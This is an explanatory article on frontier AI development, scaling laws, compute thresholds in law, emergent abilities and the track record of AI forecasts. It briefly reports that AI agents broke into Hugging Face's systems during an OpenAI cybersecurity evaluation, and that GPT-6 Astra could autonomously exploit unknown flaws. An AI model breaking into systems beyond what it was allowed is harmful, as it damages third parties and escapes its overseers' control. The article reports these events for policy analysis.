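# The unpredictability of AI development and the limits on AI research

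## How AI research proceeds and what would count as a binding limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do work people normally do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing software or guiding a robot through a room. Most leading systems today are built with deep learning. Developers run software that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a large body of examples, rather than writing out the steps the program follows.

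People often claim in public debate that nobody can reliably forecast where AI and robotics research will lead, and that almost nothing binding restrains research on the most powerful systems. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what researchers do between a first idea and a product on sale, especially with frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far.

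### One model from experiment to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis for governments, divides AI development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring a system after release. According to the report, the stages often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different ones. GPT-6 Astra, which the US company OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published a series of posts about the weeks before its release.

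Researchers developing a frontier model start by training small models, varying the data or the design, and extrapolating from the results to a model too expensive to build twice. Their main tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the amount of computation. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple formula can also describe scores on several popular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), as long as the ratio of training data to model size stays the same. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it developed its model MAI-Thinking-1 in the same way, repeatedly changing the design and data and using experiments to decide which changes to keep.

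The large training run comes next and adjusts the model's weights using data. Pretraining is its first and usually largest part. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software nudges the weights to make the token that followed more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas to train Astra, its largest run to that date, and that other AI models had a significant role in supervising the training.

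Developers track pretraining by the loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens of unseen text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token.

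Pretraining yields a model that can continue almost any text but works poorly as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the answers. OpenAI uses it to train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Microsoft AI designed its own version so that scores would keep rising over many thousands of training steps.

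Testing runs alongside training. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which abilities it tests for and what safeguards or pauses follow. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach this level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

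Reaching that verdict also took research. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark of software exploits, but OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 recent ones. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 39.0% on the new set, against 5.5% for the company's previous leading model. The new test confirmed a large jump in ability, though not the perfect score. OpenAI established this only after it had a capable model to test.

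The results also affected training. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence about safety from smaller ones, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

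A company's staff usually use a model before the public can. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, uses the term internal deployment for a developer's own use of a model before release or without any release, and notes that GPT-4 was deployed internally for six months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass evaluations of its behaviour and then went through a period of restricted use before it became more broadly available inside the company as a coding agent. The most important internal use is helping to design and train the next model. If AI systems came to develop more capable successors, this would be recursive self-improvement, which is called "full" when people take no part. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders see little of internal deployment.

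OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers and software developers. Research on the model continued after the release. The reinforcement-learning runs that OpenAI had held back in August were for future versions of Astra, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

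### Who does the work, and where research ends

Very few organisations do all of this. TecAdmin lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day period in November 2026, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba in the same period. All are closed-weight, meaning that customers can use them but not download them. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released during 2026, 12 of them in six weeks. Many of these are lighter versions for everyday work, so the number of releases doesn't show how many very large training runs took place.

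Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than most universities can afford. Academic researchers mostly study methods, test other people's models and train smaller ones. They can still make surprising progress through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite cases that needed as few as 1,000 examples.

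Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can develop the models further. According to a headline on *Models & labs*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI, Cognition recently built a coding model by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A rule that assumes a single responsible developer is poorly suited to such a case, because one company did the pretraining and another did the later training. Military laboratories also work on AI and publish only part of their work.

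It is harder in AI than in many industries to say even roughly when research stops and product development starts, because the same weights are both the research result and the product. OpenAI's launch post for Astra lists prices and spreadsheet skills, and also announces two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Pachocki's account helps explain this overlap. Pretraining creates a broad and poorly understood set of abilities, and developers then use other techniques to bring out the ones they want, so they don't design the product separately from the start.

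The interval between research and product is also short. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of business customers, covers three model families that the company released in April, July and September 2026. Product use then influences research, since developers adjust models in response to what users report, and their own engineers write code with them. A legislature that wants to regulate products and leave research free, as the European Union's AI Act partly does, has to separate two activities that continually affect each other.

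### Training compute and compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models need something they can measure, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses only for hardware speed.

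A common approximation for pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. One can also start from the hardware. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. It then performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second and reaches $10^{25}$ in just under three days.

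That last figure matters because the AI Act sets its compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as a possible source of "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two reasons for measuring compute: developers can estimate it before they build a model, and data centre operators may be able to check it. The report also finds that compute is a weak guide to risk and that better algorithms quickly make it out of date, and recommends it at most as an easy initial filter. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a compute threshold can work only if training an advanced model requires a large cluster that someone monitors and every model below the threshold is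 harmless.

Both conditions can fail. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier abilities from a model that stays below the threshold, among them training a smaller existing model further and using more computation when the model runs. Existing thresholds count only the computation used in training. They also depend on companies reporting honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical mechanism for verifying the figures companies report.

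A threshold only identifies the models a rule applies to, and the rule can be mild or severe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements, distinguishes "regulated" thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring, from "strict" ones, above which training is prohibited. One proposal it covers sets the regulated threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP and the strict threshold at $10^{27}$.

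### What makes a limit binding

A binding limit is a rule or physical obstacle that can stop or restrict a line of research whether or not the researchers agree. Three questions help decide whether a restraint qualifies.

1. At which stage does it apply? A rule about release leaves pretraining and internal deployment alone.
2. Who can enforce it? This may be a regulator, a court or the company itself. For a physical obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, the equivalent is whoever controls the supply.
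3. Can it forbid work, or only require disclosure?

Take a law that obliges developers to publish a safety report when they release a frontier model. It applies at the end, when the training is over and staff may have used the model for months. A regulator can fine a company that publishes nothing or publishes falsehoods. But a company that truthfully reports a dangerous ability has done all that the law asks, and it may go ahead. Publicity could still cost it customers or help someone to sue, so such a law is not worthless. It binds the company without limiting the research. (A disclosure law can reach further back. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 covers the risks of internal use.)

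A licence required before training is a binding limit, at least on paper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. The rule applies before pretraining, a government enforces it, and a refusal stops the run. The paper also suggests that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. In practice, the authority has to know that a run is planned, and self-reported figures may not reveal it.

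OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is harder to classify. It stopped reinforcement learning entirely, which restricted research more than any publication duty does. But the limit was not binding, because the company imposed it on itself and decided when to end it.

### Why rules depend on forecasts

An authority that licenses training also has the difficulty of deciding before the model exists. Even with results from a nearly finished model, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. A licensing officer would have had only a plan and an estimate of compute. The unpredictability of AI development therefore makes research harder to limit, because lawmakers have to specify in advance what they restrict and would need a forecast to know what to specify.

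A limit could name an ability, such as breaking into well-protected systems, but someone would have to list the dangerous abilities before they appear. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. He expects new ones once OpenAI's models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed, perhaps to a technology that has become difficult to control by then.

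Lawmakers could instead set a limit on an input or a measurement, such as training compute or the loss. Pachocki proposes common limits of this kind, which developers would agree not to cross until they can monitor their models better. No one would have to list the abilities, but someone would still have to pick the number, based on a guess about what models can do at that point and how soon they will get there.

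Such guesses can go wrong quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.05 takes more than two years at the older rate and about four months at the newer one. Loss also doesn't capture every gain in capability. In remarks reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss at all.

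Some rules, such as a flat ban on training runs above a certain size, need very little foresight. But such a ban would stop harmless work as well as dangerous work, and lawmakers would have to lower the limit whenever better methods let smaller runs do the same job.

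## What computing power predicts and what it does not

A limit on training compute or loss works only as well as those quantities predict what a model can do. Researchers can forecast a model's loss fairly closely from its size and the amount of its training data. Predicting particular abilities from the loss is much harder, and researchers still disagree about how hard.

### The formula and a worked example

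The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million weights and the largest with over 16 billion, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training. Both terms shrink slowly as $N$ and $D$ grow, because the exponents are only about a third.

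Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-analysed the 2022 data and estimated $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens:

$$L \approx 1.817 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

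Gopher, an older model, used about the same training compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher. This is worse than the prediction for Chinchilla, even though Gopher is four times larger, because Gopher was trained on too little text. When the two models were tested, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

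Scaling laws help developers decide how large a model to train and how much data to use. Under an earlier law, a developer with ten times the compute would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. That ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

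Now give Chinchilla ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data. The predicted loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. (GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is lower than $E$ in this example, which is no contradiction. The value of $E$ depends on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens, so losses from different companies are not comparable.)

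This formula's original constants were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants give a predicted loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, while the corrected ones give 1.974. That difference is about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The original constants also implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla.

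### Why a lower loss does not name an ability

Many of the tokens that go into the average loss are easy to guess, and an ability such as multiplying two numbers affects only a few. A model could get much better at multiplication while its average loss hardly changed.

The loss still indicates a model's general level of ability. Reviewing earlier work, Lourie, Hu and Cho note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. But the comparison depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another on a test of answering questions in conversation, but the order reversed when they measured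 loss on computer code.

A safety team or a regulator can use a forecast of the loss only with a second forecast of which abilities a model will have at that loss. Pachocki was talking about this second forecast when he remarked that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not rise sharply until about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Wei and colleagues stress that the threshold for an ability is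 not fixed and can fall when developers use better data.

A model's developers can misjudge why it fails. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of much the same design, by training it with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

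*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score models' answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. If the model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
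|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would probably score zero on a test of 200 such tasks, so its developers would see no sign of the ability. If its accuracy per step then improved steadily, its score would stay near zero for a long time before rising sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

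The argument is convincing for arithmetic, but it settles less than the title suggests. Someone who wants a ten-step task done, whether a tax return or a break-in to a computer network, needs all ten steps done, so the strict score is the relevant one. Smooth progress on the individual steps helps forecasters only if they have measured those steps. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss improved while accuracy stayed flat, and they could not tell from the loss when accuracy would start to rise.

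Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked how models performed during training on two multiple-choice exams, one of them MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They scored each model by accuracy and by two gradual measures, including the probability it gave to the correct answer. All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point, then improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens within models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

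*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines how chance affects whether a model gains an ability. Training begins from random weights, and researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they don't see how much the outcome varies. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to succeed, and that likelihood rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump by chance.

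Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they switched to a gradual score. They found the same split after resetting part of a real language model 80 times and retraining it on a mix of news and exam questions. Some copies with 500 million weights learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero, while copies with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently. These models are small, and nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run 80 times to check whether the pattern holds. If it does, even a perfect scaling law could give a developer who trains a frontier model once only the odds of each outcome.

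### How well researchers can forecast task scores

Since 2025, several teams have measured how often scores follow a usable trend, and their results seem at first to conflict. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or had too much noise or too little trend for a line to fit. The trend on a single task could also change with details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices. The team highlighted three examples of this among ten tasks that two research groups had both used.

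Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, were much more successful. They trained 130 models and related accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute $C$, without going through the loss:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

They fitted this on runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

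The two results are compatible because the teams asked different questions. Lourie and colleagues asked whether performance on a task follows a simple line, and used whatever tasks the earlier study contained. Krajewski and colleagues asked how accurate forecasts are on popular benchmarks when extrapolating a fairly short distance. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it leaves their method with no data to fit until an ability has begun to show.

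A more flexible method can predict scores somewhat better than a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on the score histories of many published models to predict how a model's scores will continue. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also starts from scores that a model has already achieved.

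Prediction is hardest when scores are near zero, which is also the most relevant case for dangerous abilities. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier in small steps by giving the model part of the solution, such as the first third, or the whole text with most of the words hidden. Small models that fail the plain test pass some of the easier versions. On GSM8K, one family of models scored almost zero until $10^{22}$ FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The team then fitted a single curve relating scores to both the amount of help and the size of the model, and used it to predict the score of a large model with no help.

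In the best case, a stronger model that had seen the solution gave hints that influenced each word the small model chose. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP of compute, the researchers predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and three mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

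This is probably the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants early warning, but it has limits. The large models already existed, so the method was tested on known outcomes. The main results exclude cases where even the largest model scored zero on the plain test, so they don't cover abilities that no model in the family has yet shown. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, which people can write only for abilities they have thought of.

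### Methods that change the curve

All these forecasts assume that the large model will be a bigger version of the small ones. The constants in a scaling law apply to one combination of model design, kind of data and training method. When developers change that combination, they need new constants, and sometimes pretraining loss is no longer the right measure to track.

Developers changed the recipe in this way when they used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through long chains of steps. Bengio and colleagues report large gains in mathematics, programming and science. No one could have forecast those gains from a scaling law for pretraining because, as Pachocki concedes, step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower the loss. Bengio and colleagues add that most of the evidence for reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how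 far the gains carry over to fields such as law.

With reasoning, a model also no longer has one fixed level of ability, because the same weights score higher when the user pays for more computation per answer. Part of this gain is predictable. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Krajewski and colleagues could forecast how the chance of at least one correct program grows with the number of attempts, with an average error of about 3 points. However, repeated attempts are simpler than long reasoning, and most real tasks have no program that can pick out the correct attempt.

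Better tools around an existing model can have a similar effect without further training. Some AI systems have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. According to Bengio and colleagues, such advances often depend more on how engineers build a model into a larger system than on whether the model is the newest.

Small experiments can also mislead developers about a new method. Wei and colleagues describe several that did nothing for small models, or harmed them, and helped large ones. Asking a model to write out its steps improved on ordinary prompting only at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Training models to follow written instructions made them worse at $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP or below and better at $10^{23}$. A team that tested either idea only on cheap models would have had good reason to drop it. (Other researchers soon got instruction-following to work in smaller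 models of a different design, so this threshold moved as well.)

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers try to summarise all such improvements as algorithmic efficiency, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that compute falls to a third within a year, efficiency has tripled. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates of about 3 times a year for image recognition since 2012 and a similar or higher rate for language models. It also cites a newer estimate of about 6 times a year, based on scores from many benchmarks. These estimates are very uncertain. The figure of 6 has a range of 1 to 50, and other estimates go as high as 16 to 60 times a year.

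Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in what they count. Estimates based on image recognition or pretraining loss cover the effect of better designs and training methods on one narrow measure. Benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning, reasoning and better data, so estimates based on them should be higher. Results also depend on whether an estimate follows developers at the frontier or those catching up, who can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. The newer estimates cover only a few years, so one very efficient model can change the result a great deal. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although, as Bengio and colleagues note, OpenAI likely trained it with less compute.

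How long a legal threshold on computing power covers an ability depends on how quickly the computing power needed to produce that ability falls. Suppose an ability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to produce today and a law applies above $10^{25}$. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers could produce it below the threshold after about 25 months. At a factor of 6 it would take about 15 months, at 16 about 10 months, and at 60 less than 7.

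Long-range forecasts are even more uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about 10 times a year by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. If the factor for algorithms were 6 instead of 3, the total after five years would be 32 times larger. The calculation also doesn't predict what a model could do with the extra compute.

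### Before and after a training run

Before a large training run, a developer can choose a good balance of model size and data and predict the loss, provided that the training recipe stays the same. Developers can often forecast average scores on established benchmarks too. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems using models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. Meta forecast some scores for its Llama 3 model in two steps. It used compute to predict the probability of the correct answer, then used that probability to predict accuracy. In Apple's experiments, two-step forecasts were less accurate than forecasts made directly from compute, because the errors from each step add up.

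These are forecasts of averages. OpenAI noted that performance on individual programming problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the overall trend was smooth. An average is enough to decide whether a training run is worth its cost, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will be able to do one specific dangerous thing.

To learn what a model can do, developers still rely mostly on testing it once it exists, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability. A good score shows that the model can do a task, but a model that can do it may still score badly because the testers used the wrong prompt. Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task. A model's abilities can also change after release, when users allow it more computation or connect it to better tools.

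## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Developers can test a finished model, but legislators who want rules in place before dangerous abilities appear need some idea of what models will be able to do years from now. A well-known philosophical argument implies that nobody can predict this when progress depends on new discoveries.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. He thought the same limit applied to any person or machine trying to predict its own future results.

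The argument applies to some AI forecasts. Most language models use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Nobody could have described it in a 2015 forecast without inventing it.

But a forecaster often doesn't need to know what a discovery will be. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who sees chess programs improving steadily can estimate when one will beat the world champion without knowing how its programmers will manage it. Popper accepted that people can predict certain developments under certain conditions. His argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not estimating how fast a field will move. Such estimates can still be wrong, because progress may slow when discoveries become rarer or speed up when several arrive together, so their accuracy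 can only be judged by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from this. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after 39 years, which was about four times as long as they had predicted.

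Other researchers were more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) cites a survey that Donald Michie reported in 1973, in which most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right by most definitions, since it had not arrived by 2023.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern in these predictions as a "moving horizon", because forecasters tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast. Simon's forecast of twenty years fits this pattern well. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is small, but if the pattern is real, many of these dates are weak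 evidence about the state of the technology.

Later surveys asked for probabilities, which are harder to prove wrong. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 170 people working in AI gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. No such machine existed by 2022, but this hardly counts against a forecast that gave it only a 10% chance. Only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Researchers who specialised in general AI were the most likely to reply, and they typically gave earlier dates than the rest.

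### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to judge because the outcome is a number and is known within a few years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they had forecast on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

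The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for their strong records in earlier tournaments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

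| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84, so both groups did badly and the experts were only slightly better.

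Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple methods.

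The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

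The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a set of just 15 problems. A reader commented under the post that each of the previous top four models had solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three, which is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.

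In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and close to the other two.

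### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known recent forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario describes month by month how AI agents might speed up AI research until they surpass people in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put most of the probability after it, because a breakthrough can't happen in the past but may come very late.

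The scenario's authors could check it because it contained many figures. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they assessed their forecast and found that progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. They also moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to between 2029 and 2032. The first grading put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, and a later one put it at about 75%.

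The period from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 33 months. At 65% of the forecast pace, the same progress would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and end in December 2028. These estimates assume that the pace stays at a constant percentage of the forecast, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so an early delay could grow or shrink. In August 2026, the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had moved slightly earlier again after it revised its model.

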